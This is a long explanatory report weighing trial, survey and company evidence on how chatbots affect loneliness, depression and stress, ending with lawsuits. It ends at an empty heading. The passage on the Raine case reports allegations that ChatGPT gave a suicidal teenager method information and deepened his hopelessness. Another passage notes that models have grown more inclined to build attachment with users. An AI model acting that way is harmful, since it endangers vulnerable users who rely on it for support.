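The students completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which asks about feelings such as being left out or lacking companionship, before the study and on day 15. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another student and by about 2% in each of the other groups. Only the drop among those who texted another student was statistically significant. These percentages cannot be converted into Cohen's d without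 knowing how much the scores varied, so they are hard to compare with the results of other trials.

Students reported less negative mood after talking to the chatbot Sam than after writing in a journal. Their positive mood and sense of isolation did not improve, but both improved among students who texted a peer.

The researchers had a GPT model rate about 2,000 daily conversations, and Sam scored well above the human partners for empathy, so a lack of warmth doesn't explain the result. But the students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and Li suspects that people feel less lonely partly because they can give support as well as receive it. A fellow student can also invite someone to a study group or a party. The trial did not test either explanation, but the students' later behaviour fits both. When the researchers left the chat rooms open for an extra week, 33% of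 those paired with another student kept chatting, compared with 14% of those paired with Sam. In the journal group, 3% kept writing.

Petrova's *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (2026) points out that the student pairs had met briefly in person before they began texting, which may have given them an advantage. Most of the students were also not very lonely at the start. Dunn notes that students have many chances to socialise, and that a chatbot might do more for isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

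The students who used Sam did no worse than those who kept a journal, so the trial doesn't support the idea that chatbots make people lonelier. But loneliness fell more among students who texted a classmate, so students who talk to a chatbot instead of a classmate may miss out on that benefit.

### Relief after a single chat

De Freitas and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In an experiment in April 2023, they assigned people recruited online to spend 15 minutes on one of several activities and asked them to rate their loneliness on a 100-point scale just before and just after. One activity was chatting with Jessie, a talkative companion chatbot that ran on a version of GPT-3. The table shows the main groups.

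| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatting with the AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot and the human stranger lowered loneliness by about the same amount (d = 0.25 and 0.24, respectively, comparing scores before and after). The evidence is weak for the abstract's ranking of the chatbot above YouTube. Loneliness fell by 3.7 points more with the chatbot than with YouTube, but the published test statistics imply a margin of error of about 4.7 points. The difference between using the chatbot and doing nothing is much clearer, although spending 15 minutes alone without any device may itself make people feel lonely.

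A longer experiment, run over a week in April 2024, used GPT-4. The final analysis covered 314 people who talked to Jessie for 15 minutes a day and 362 who only rated their loneliness once a day. Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during a chat (d = 0.20). After chatting, people were also about five points (just under 0.2 standard deviations) less lonely than the comparison group.

Most of that relief seems to have worn off by the next session. Loneliness fell by about six points in each chat but by only about one point from one day to the next, and the daily decline was at least as fast among people who never talked to Jessie. The gap between the two groups did not widen over the week, as it would have if the benefits had accumulated. Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes the researchers as saying that AI companions reduce "momentary feelings of loneliness".

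How the chatbot talked made a large difference to this short-term relief. In another experiment, 1,381 people talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, to a formal assistant that gave no emotional responses, or to a bot that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the assistant, and barely changed with the limited bot. Jessie's advantage was 0.50 standard deviations over the limited bot and 0.38 over the assistant. On average, people rated how "heard" they felt at 71 out of 100 with Jessie and 25 with the assistant. All three bots ran on the same model, so the difference came from their instructions.

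Timing and comparison groups explain most of the conflict with the UBC trial. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness within minutes of a chat and compared chatting with doing nothing or filling in a questionnaire. The UBC team measured loneliness after two weeks and compared chatting with a small daily task. Both teams found that people felt better in some way straight after a chat. Human contact may also take time to help. A stranger and a chatbot did equally well over 15 minutes, but two weeks of daily texting gave the student time to get to know the stranger.

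### Four weeks with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial of a general-purpose chatbot, run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

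Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one is better or worse than going without. Loneliness fell very slightly overall, but the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could be the reason.

Differences between the assigned groups were tiny. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people using the neutral voice ended up about 0.04 points less lonely than those using text, and people using the engaging voice about 0.03 points less lonely. People assigned to personal topics ended up about 0.03 points lonelier than those who could talk about anything. These comparisons are not purely randomised, because the analysis adjusted for time spent with the chatbot. That adjustment can distort the results, since being assigned a voice version led people to spend more time on it.

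Fang and colleagues also found that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and socialised less at the end of the month, after allowing for how lonely and sociable they were at the start. The researchers didn't assign how long people used the chatbot, so this is a correlation. Time with the chatbot may have replaced time with friends, or people who had a bad month may have become lonelier and turned to the chatbot more. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the team's two preregistered research questions, which were about voice and topic, not time spent. Use was also light compared with that of devoted companion users, averaging five minutes a day overall and 28 for the heaviest user.

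In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of a chatbot's warmth. They adjusted the internal workings of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and designed to build a relationship with the user. They assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

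The warmer versions gave people a bigger immediate mood boost than the colder ones, but the boost shrank over the weeks. At the end, the researchers found no detectable difference in "social health", a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. The estimate was 0.04 standard deviations in favour of the warmer versions (range −0.02 to 0.10), so warmth had at most a very small effect. People still grew more attached to the warmer versions, felt sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in having an AI companion in future.

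Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British politics. Those who discussed emotional matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, so the gap probably reflects a small benefit from the political conversations more than harm from the emotional ones. This second comparison is less secure because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the separate group.

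### Depression and the Therabot trial

The first well-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot, which composes its own replies instead of following a script, tested Therabot. Nicholas Jacobson's laboratory at Dartmouth College has been developing Therabot since 2019. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that the team enrolled 210 people with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The team gave 106 of them unlimited access to Therabot for four weeks and the other 104 none. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, where the laboratory is based, says the researchers recruited participants through advertisements on Meta's platforms and put the comparison group on a waiting list.

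Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among people with depression who used Therabot. That figure compares their symptoms before and after, so it includes any improvement they would have made without the chatbot. Comparing their improvement with that of people on the waiting list is fairer. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an outside appraisal, concludes that Therabot reduced symptoms.

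A waiting list is a weak comparison. People on one get little attention, know they are missing out, and may put off seeking other help because they expect treatment later. The Therabot users had a new product, regular prompts and a reason to expect improvement. The trial shows that this package worked better than waiting, but not how much of the benefit came from the conversations themselves or whether a human therapist would have done better. Staff also monitored the conversations and could step in, so the trial did not test what happens when a depressed person uses a chatbot without supervision.

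### ChatGPT, group therapy and ordinary care

Few of Pew's respondents can have used anything like Therabot, and many probably had ChatGPT in mind. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of chatbot in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They randomly divided 147 English-speaking adults into three groups. One used ChatMind, a therapy chatbot that helps people define a problem and find a small step towards solving it. Another talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and the third used neither. The first two groups were supposed to have three conversations a week for three weeks.

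Compared with no intervention, ChatMind lowered depression scores by 0.47 standard deviations and ChatGPT by 0.44, or about 2.7 and 2.5 points on the PHQ-9. This questionnaire, scored from 0 to 27, asks how often people have had nine symptoms in the past two weeks. Both effects were smaller than the roughly 3.3 points that researchers commonly treat as the smallest change that matters to a patient. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on scores from another depression questionnaire, which covers how much symptoms interfere with daily life.

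The trial was a pilot, and its result for ChatGPT is tentative. More than a third of participants did not complete the final survey. The researchers had not registered a hypothesis comparing ChatGPT with no intervention, and they did not correct that comparison for the number of tests they ran. Participants were mostly enthusiastic about AI, knew which group they were in, and were not in psychiatric treatment. Kuta and colleagues found almost no difference between ChatGPT and ChatMind, but the estimate was uncertain enough that either could have had a moderate advantage.

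*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, describes a much larger trial in Israel with a more demanding comparison, face-to-face group therapy. The trial assigned 995 distressed university students to group therapy, an AI platform called Kai or a waiting list for 12 weeks. At the end, students using Kai scored two points lower on the PHQ-9 than those on the waiting list. Their depression outcomes were similar to those of students in group therapy, according to ConsultantLive.

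Kai beat group therapy on anxiety by 2.17 points and the waiting list by 2.15. Group therapy therefore did no more for anxiety than waiting did, which makes Kai's lead over it less impressive. Kai also had human backup. According to EurekAlert!, the system alerts a round-the-clock support team when a user shows signs of acute distress.

Only one of these trials studied patients already waiting for psychological treatment, and it found no sign of a benefit. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a London trial of Wysa, a mental health chatbot, among people the National Health Service had referred for talking therapy. Average depression scores changed by 2.62 points over 12 weeks with Wysa and 2.59 without it. The researchers randomised only 76 people and lost touch with 30 of them, so they could easily have missed a difference of two or three points.

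### Pooled results and the choice of comparison

Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many trials, put the average reduction in depression at between about 0.3 and 0.5 standard deviations:

- Zhong and colleagues found a reduction of 0.26 across 18 trials in 2024, according to *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026).
- *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, on adolescents and young adults, gives 0.43 from 17 comparisons.
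- *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* gives 0.40 from ten studies of chatbots that teach people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits.
- *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* gives 0.46 from 11 trials, but with a range that runs from a reduction of 1.02 to an increase of 0.10.

The reviews probably share many of the same trials, so their four results are not independent confirmations. Results also vary between trials. The review of 11 trials estimates that the true effect in a new, comparable setting could be anything from a reduction of 1.50 to an increase of 0.58, so the average reduction of 0.46 is a poor guide to the effect of any particular chatbot.

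Many of the pooled trials tested older technology. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* that most reviews have covered chatbots that follow rules or choose from stored replies. In the review of adolescents and young adults, chatbots that choose from stored replies had the most reliable effect on depression. The effect of generative chatbots was potentially large, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

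Pooling trials can also hide what each chatbot was compared with. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* that earlier reviews have often mixed different comparison groups. In individual trials, ChatMind beat no intervention by 0.47 standard deviations but ChatGPT by only 0.03. Kai clearly beat a waiting list on depression and roughly matched group therapy. On loneliness, Sam did no better than a one-sentence journal. A chatbot's advantage tends to shrink when the comparison group also has something to do, and part of the benefit may come from having any regular activity or someone checking in.

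It is less clear whether the improvement lasts. Zhong and colleagues found that benefits peaked at around eight weeks and no substantial effect on depression or anxiety remained at a three-month follow-up. But in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, the Israeli researchers Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) compared the same three options among 977 students and found that those who had used the AI were still doing better on anxiety and well-being three months after the programme ended.

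Some of the researchers have a stake in the products. OpenAI employees helped run the ChatGPT trial with MIT, and ChatMind's parent company also owns an app through which Kuta and colleagues recruited participants. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a well-being app called Flourish. The paper's first two authors work for the app's maker, although colleagues without ties to the company collected the data. Independent replication would make these results more convincing, though the ties alone don't make them wrong.

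### Stress

Trials provide the least evidence on stress, the one item on which the public was only mildly negative. The best pooled figure, from *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, is a reduction of 0.41 standard deviations, close to that review's figure for depression. It comes from only six studies, all of adolescents or young adults.

A broader review, *The Emerging Roles of AI in Self-Directed Stress Management*, includes studies that did not measure whether people were less stressed than they would have been without a chatbot. In a Dutch experiment with 107 adults, people who talked to a chatbot about mindfulness rated whether it had reduced their stress at about 3.6 on average, where 3 was neutral. These ratings are opinions about the chatbot, much like those users give in surveys. An Australian study of an app for fathers reported mainly on how usable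 and engaging the app was.

Newer experiments address narrower questions. *Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2026) compares an AI activity for stress with an established AI tool that helps people rethink negative thoughts. Because both groups used AI, the experiment can't show whether either approach works better than no AI. *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2026) reports a feasibility study of a single session designed to help people see a stressful situation differently. Researchers run feasibility studies before deciding whether a full trial is worthwhile.

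Anxiety overlaps with stress and has been studied more, but the results conflict. Kai lowered anxiety by about two points on a 21-point scale. Zhong and colleagues found a small average reduction of 0.19 standard deviations. The review of chatbots that teach people to change unhelpful thoughts found almost no reduction (0.03 standard deviations) across eight studies with 1,161 participants.

These studies also leave out practical help, such as breaking a task into steps or drafting an awkward email. This help may reduce stress by making the problem itself smaller, and experiments on mindfulness or negative thoughts would not measure that effect.

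### Whether the public's ordering matches

The trial results only partly match the public's ranking of the three problems. The public was most negative about chatbots' effect on loneliness, where researchers have also found the least lasting benefit. But the public was almost as negative about depression, where trials have found improvement most consistently. There is too little evidence on stress to say whether the public is right to be less worried about it, and the one review that covers both stress and depression found about the same effect on each.

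The trial results also differ from public opinion on the direction of the effect. None of the trials found that chatbot users ended up clearly worse off, on average, than people who went without one. The public could still be right, because most trials tested chatbots that researchers or companies had designed or instructed to be supportive, and rare cases of serious harm would barely change an average score.

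### What trials cannot show

Trials of this size are as likely as surveys to miss rare, severe harm. If such harm affected two in every 1,000 users, a trial with 106 users, like Therabot's, would have an 81% chance of including nobody who was harmed. If two in 1,000 people would come to serious harm anyway and chatbots doubled the rate, researchers would need about 12,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the increase. Kuta and colleagues reported no safety incidents among 147 participants, but one would expect that result even if chatbots were dangerous to a small minority.

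The trials are also short. The longest lasted 12 weeks, with a follow-up three months later, which might not be long enough to detect harm that builds up slowly. Someone may talk to the same companion for years, but a trial of that length would be hard to run because researchers would have to persuade the comparison group to stay away from chatbots.

These trials mostly leave out people in crisis who use a chatbot without supervision. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, the Therabot and Kai trials had staff who could intervene, and Kirk and colleagues monitored participants throughout. These precautions are necessary, since it would be unethical to assign a suicidal person to an untested chatbot without supervision. But they also mean the trials don't test the situation that worries many people most, in which someone talks to a chatbot alone and nobody else knows.

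Companies release new models faster than researchers can test them. The trials on loneliness used GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, and newer models were available by June 2026, when Pew ran its survey. These may be better at recognising danger, but also at keeping people talking. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the tendency to build a relationship with the user had grown steadily over that period. The typical 2025 model was closest to the moderately warm version in their trial, which was the version people became most attached to.

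## What observation of real use shows

People who turn to chatbots for companionship or emotional support report lower well-being and more symptoms of depression and anxiety than people who don't. It is much less clear that chatbots are the cause. The largest study to follow people over time found no later rise in depression among frequent AI users. Another found that lonely people used chatbots more and then felt lonelier, but only on one of two measures. In OpenAI's records, a small share of ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or psychosis each week, but the records don't establish whether ChatGPT made them worse.

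### Three explanations for a link

Suppose a survey finds that people who confide in a chatbot are more depressed than people who don't. The chatbot may be making them more depressed, perhaps by taking up evenings they would have spent with friends. They may have been depressed already and turned to the chatbot for relief, which researchers call reverse causation. Or something else, such as a divorce, may have both depressed them and left them with nobody to talk to at night, which researchers call confounding.

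All three can be true at once, and together they can hide a benefit. Suppose new users score 12 on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and a chatbot lowers their score to 10. If non-users average 6, users would score four points worse in a survey, even though the chatbot had helped them.

Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations using a cross-sectional study, which measures use and symptoms at one moment. They can adjust for other causes they have measured, such as age and income, but not for those they haven't, such as a divorce. Following the same people over time can show whether use or distress came first, though a third factor could still cause both. Randomised trials largely avoid these problems, but they have mostly tested short-term use of supportive chatbots.

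### Character.AI users and their conversations

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed observational study, combined questionnaires with real conversations. The Stanford-led team surveyed 1,131 US adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters. The team recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

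Participants gave their main reason for using chatbots and described their relationship with their favourite one in their own words. They also reported how intensively they used chatbots, how much they opened up to them, and how many relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters. The well-being score was the average of their answers to six statements about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging.

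For a $20 bonus, 237 of them also donated chat histories totalling 4,664 conversations and 464,687 messages, or about 2,000 messages per person. One AI model summarised each conversation, and another sorted the summaries by purpose. Three people checked a sample and, on average, agreed with 97% of the summaries and 93% of the classifications.

The conversations matter because people's stated reasons for using chatbots were a poor guide to what they did. Only 12% named companionship as their main reason, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and 93% of those who donated chats had at least one conversation that the model classed as companionship. Some of this was fiction, as romantic role-play appeared in 68% of the donated conversations, and someone writing a love story is not necessarily looking for comfort.

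People who named companionship as their main reason scored 0.48 points lower on well-being (range 0.25 to 0.70) than people with other reasons, after adjusting for intensity of use, age, gender, relationship status and time on the platform. Single people scored lower than people in a relationship by almost the same amount (0.47). Judging from the spread of answers to the six statements, 0.48 points is roughly a third of a standard deviation, which is conventionally considered between a small and a medium difference.

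The gap was smaller, at 0.32 points, when the researchers identified companionship from people's own descriptions, and well-being was also lower among people whose donated chats contained more of it. All three measures link companionship to lower well-being, so the result is unlikely to come from the wording of one question. The size of the gap is less certain, because it was only 0.22 points and barely distinguishable from zero in a model that accounted for people's close ties but not for how intensively they used chatbots.

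### Few friends and heavy use

People with few close ties were slightly more likely to use chatbots for companionship. Overall, 12% named companionship as their main reason, and people whose networks were one standard deviation smaller than average were three percentage points more likely to do so. People with fewer ties were also more willing to tell a chatbot about themselves.

If chatbots made up for missing friends, having few friends should matter less to the well-being of people who use chatbots for companionship. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this. Among companionship users, a social network one standard deviation larger was associated with well-being about 0.56 points higher, compared with about 0.49 points among other users. Given the uncertainty, companionship use could have offset up to about three-tenths of the difference in well-being between people with smaller and larger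 networks, but the best estimate is that it offset none.

Across all users, those who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being, but among people who named companionship as their main reason, well-being barely varied with intensity. The gap between this group and people with other main reasons was about 0.1 points among light users and about 0.7 among heavy users. It was wider among heavy users because those with other reasons reported higher well-being than their light-use counterparts. The pattern did not appear clearly in the other two measures of companionship.

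The results on self-disclosure are more consistent with the worry that chatbots hurt users. Companionship users who disclosed more about themselves reported lower well-being, by about 0.3 points for each standard deviation of disclosure, though this result also depended on the question about people's main reason for using chatbots.

Stanford HAI's summary of the paper, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), reports that intense use was associated with poor well-being among people with small social networks. In the paper's own analysis, however, intense use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among people with few close ties. The summary also quotes Diyi Yang, who leads the laboratory, as saying that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". A single survey cannot show that engaging with AI makes people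 lonelier, and the paper acknowledges that reverse causation could explain its results.

Every participant used Character.AI, so the study compares people who use it for different reasons. It doesn't compare them with people who use no chatbot, though many of Pew's respondents were probably judging something closer to that comparison.

### Depression and anxiety among users

In the survey of 18-to-24-year-olds that JAMA Network Open published on 30 November 2026, those who had sought mental health support from a chatbot in the past month were 2.2 times as likely as the rest to have clinically significant depressive symptoms. They were also 88% more likely to have symptoms of anxiety, HealthDay reports.

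HealthDay also reports the result in reverse, saying that young people with symptoms of depression were more than twice as likely to have used a chatbot. Both versions can be right because the figures are probably odds ratios, which are the same in either direction. For the same reason, a ratio of 2.2 does not show whether the symptoms or the chatbot use came first.

Some reverse causation is almost inevitable. People seek mental health support because they feel bad, just as people take painkillers because they are in pain, so young people who have asked a chatbot for help are likely to be more distressed than others.

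They were no more likely to have consulted a mental health professional, although they were more likely to have turned to friends or family. Since they had more symptoms, one might expect them to see professionals more often, so chatbots could be replacing some treatment. Many could also have used a chatbot because they couldn't find or afford a therapist. In the RAND survey of people aged 12 to 21, by contrast, McBain and colleagues found 89% higher odds of chatbot use among those who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health. That could mean distressed young people try several sources of help, but talking to a family doctor is not the same as seeing a therapist.

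The link between AI use and depression is weaker among adults of all ages. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people from opt-in panels in April and May 2025. About 10% said they used AI at least once a day, for any purpose.

People who used AI once a day scored 1.1 points higher on the PHQ-9 than people who never used it, after adjustment for age, gender, education, income, race and type of area. That difference is well below the about 3.3 points that researchers consider large enough to matter to a patient. Before adjustment, 32% of people who used AI at least daily scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for considering treatment, compared with 26% of everyone else.

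Social media use did not account for the link between AI use and depression symptoms. Only personal use of AI, not use for work or school, went with more symptoms. People who used AI several times a day scored 0.9 points above non-users, no more than once-a-day users did. If AI use caused depression, we would expect more use to go with more symptoms, unless the harm levels off.

The link between frequent AI use and depression was clear among people aged 25 to 64 but not among those aged 18 to 24. In that younger group, use for mental health support was associated with much more depression, so what people use a chatbot for may matter more than how often they use it. But the survey included only 214 daily users under 25 and could have missed a modest link. Perlis and colleagues say their results are equally consistent with AI use causing depression and with depression leading to AI use, and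 that neither may be the case.

### Following the same people over time

The same team then looked for a change in symptoms over time. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) uses survey waves from June 2024 to January 2025 to imitate a randomised trial. In this method, researchers describe the trial they would have liked to run, then use survey data to compare people who happened to do what each trial group would have been assigned to do. They weight the groups to make them as similar as possible at the start.

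People who used AI several times a week or more ended up with PHQ-9 scores 0.18 points lower than other people's, relative to their starting scores. The range was 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher, so the difference could easily be zero. An average rise of 1.1 points, the size of the gap in the 2025 survey, would be well outside that range. The researchers concluded that confounding may have produced the earlier findings, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *US study finds no link between AI use and depression*.

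This is the best evidence against the idea that using AI makes the average adult depressed, but it is much weaker evidence about emotional support. Only about a fifth of chatbot users in Pew's February 2026 survey sought such support. If the same was true of frequent users in 2024, and only that fifth were harmed, their scores could have risen by almost three points each without taking the average outside the range. Only 3,109 of the study's 19,099 initial participants returned, and some people who got worse may not have been among them. The study also spanned less than seven months.

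In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn followed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year and asked specifically about social use of chatbots. Elizabeth Dunn also worked on the University of British Columbia texting trial. Hedrih (2026) describes the study in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys, which were about four months apart. In any one survey, between 26% and 30% had used a chatbot for social purposes, including advice on life decisions as well as conversation and company.

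People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. This supports the idea that the links in other surveys arise partly because isolated people turn to chatbots. But increased use also tended to be followed by greater isolation in the next survey, as we would expect if chatbots made people lonelier.

On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but more chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected. The isolation measure was a single question, so passing moods affect it more, while the broader measure is steadier and might miss a small change. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. They asked about events such as moving house and breakups, but other changes, such as an illness or losing a job, could have increased both chatbot use and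 isolation.

For *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford team also followed up with Character.AI users after an average of 12 months. Of 1,182 people, 439 responded, including 108 who had stopped using the chatbots. After accounting for initial well-being and current use, the researchers found no clear direct link between well-being a year later and how intensively people had used the chatbots at the start, how much they had opened up to them, or whether they had used them for companionship.

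The paper's subtitle nevertheless says that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being "through lower human interaction". The researchers base this on a chain of correlations. People who used chatbots more at the start tended to use them more a year later. People who used them more at that point spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Multiplying the last two correlations gives an estimate of the effect through in-person contact. For intensity of use, the estimate is tiny, at about −0.02 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of use (−0.17 × 0.14).

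A bigger problem is that the researchers measured current use, time with other people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so the correlations, as in a cross-sectional study, can't show which changed first. Someone who becomes depressed might stop seeing friends and talk to a chatbot more as a result. Dropout adds to the uncertainty, since heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this as far as they could, but no correction can account for dropout caused by factors nobody measured.

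### What company records count

Chatbot companies can see far more conversations than any outside researcher. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated how many of its weekly users show signs of three kinds of trouble.

| Signs in conversations | % of weekly users | Per million weekly users | % of messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07 | 700 | 0.01 |
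| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15 | 1,500 | 0.05 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 | 1,500 | 0.03 |

The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a longer period. The share of users who show suicidal signs in a year could be anywhere from about 0.15%, if the same people show them every week, to nearly 8%, if they are different people each week and the user base stays the same. OpenAI's estimates don't show where in that range the yearly share falls.

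To find these conversations, OpenAI writes detailed definitions of each kind of trouble, has outside clinicians review them, and measures how often the signs appear. Researchers at OpenAI and MIT had earlier used AI models to sort conversations by emotional content. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* describes how they used the models to detect five broad themes, such as loneliness and dependence, and 20 narrower signs, such as seeking support or using pet names. They analyzed roughly 3 million voice conversations from 6,000 heavy ChatGPT users, who are unlikely to represent typical users.

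Rare signs are hard to count accurately. Suppose 1,000 people in a hypothetical group of a million users show signs of suicidal planning. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 900 people correctly and 999 by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges this problem, says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

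Detectors also miss people who never mention their distress or who reveal it only through small hints over many messages. In a later post on recognising context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI says signals of risk can be subtle or buried in ordinary conversation, and calls recognising them a difficult, long-term challenge.

Even a perfect detector would count distress in conversations whether or not the conversations caused it. About a quarter of the adults in the 2025 survey by Perlis and colleagues had at least moderate symptoms of depression, including many who never used AI. Any service with many users will therefore have many depressed users, even if it does them no harm. A person who writes to ChatGPT about suicide may have felt suicidal for months beforehand, and the conversation may have made things better, worse or neither.

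Emotional attachment is a partial exception, because nobody can become attached to ChatGPT without using it. But attachment is not always harmful, and OpenAI tries to separate healthy engagement from attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. A conversation may show only part of the user's situation. A user who says she prefers ChatGPT to her friends may have drifted away from them because of ChatGPT, or may have had few friends to begin with.

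OpenAI also measures how often ChatGPT's replies fall short of the company's standards, which relates more closely to harm. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced such replies by about 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with the version released in August 2025. In a test of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations on those subjects, 91% of the updated model's replies met the standards, up from 77%. These figures cover only what ChatGPT wrote, and OpenAI would need to know what happened to people after the conversations to learn whether they were safer as a result.

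## Individual cases, lawsuits and clinical reports

Families have been suing chatbot companies over deaths since October 2024. In early December 2026, the best-known case against OpenAI, brought by the parents of Adam Raine, was still unresolved, and the best-known case against Character.AI had ended in a settlement. Neither has produced a finding that a chatbot caused a death. Cases like these can show that a harm is possible and how it might come about, but not how common it is. (People in the United States who are thinking about suicide can call or text 988 to reach a crisis line.)

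Kikuchi and colleagues linked to two news stories. The New York Times article was about the Raine case, and the NPR story was about advice in the medical journal JAMA Psychiatry that clinicians should ask patients about AI use.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about ways to end his life when he asked for it, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Their lawyers wrote that a trusted person might have urged him to get professional help, while ChatGPT "pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place".

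Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* lists the claims as wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability. Under strict liability, a maker can be responsible for a defective product even if it was not careless. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). They also allege that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm.

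On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how ChatGPT blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services. The company wrote that its top priority was "making sure ChatGPT doesn’t make a hard moment worse". Its stated hope of improving these safeguards is not an admission that weak ones caused Adam's death.

In November 2026, OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss a separate group of 41 suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). OpenAI argues that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as speech, and that ChatGPT is an online service, not a product. Those suits concern a user's violence against other people, and a ruling on them would not bind the state court in San Francisco. But the second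 argument also matters to the Raines, because strict products liability applies only to products.

In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy joined the Raine case with 11 other suits against OpenAI and paused all 12 until a judge was assigned to handle them together. OpenAI supported the move, and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, opposed it. By late July there were about two dozen suits. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, in litigation that could last years.

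In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* shows that families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco on 1 December. None of these procedural steps decides whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death.

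### The Garcia case

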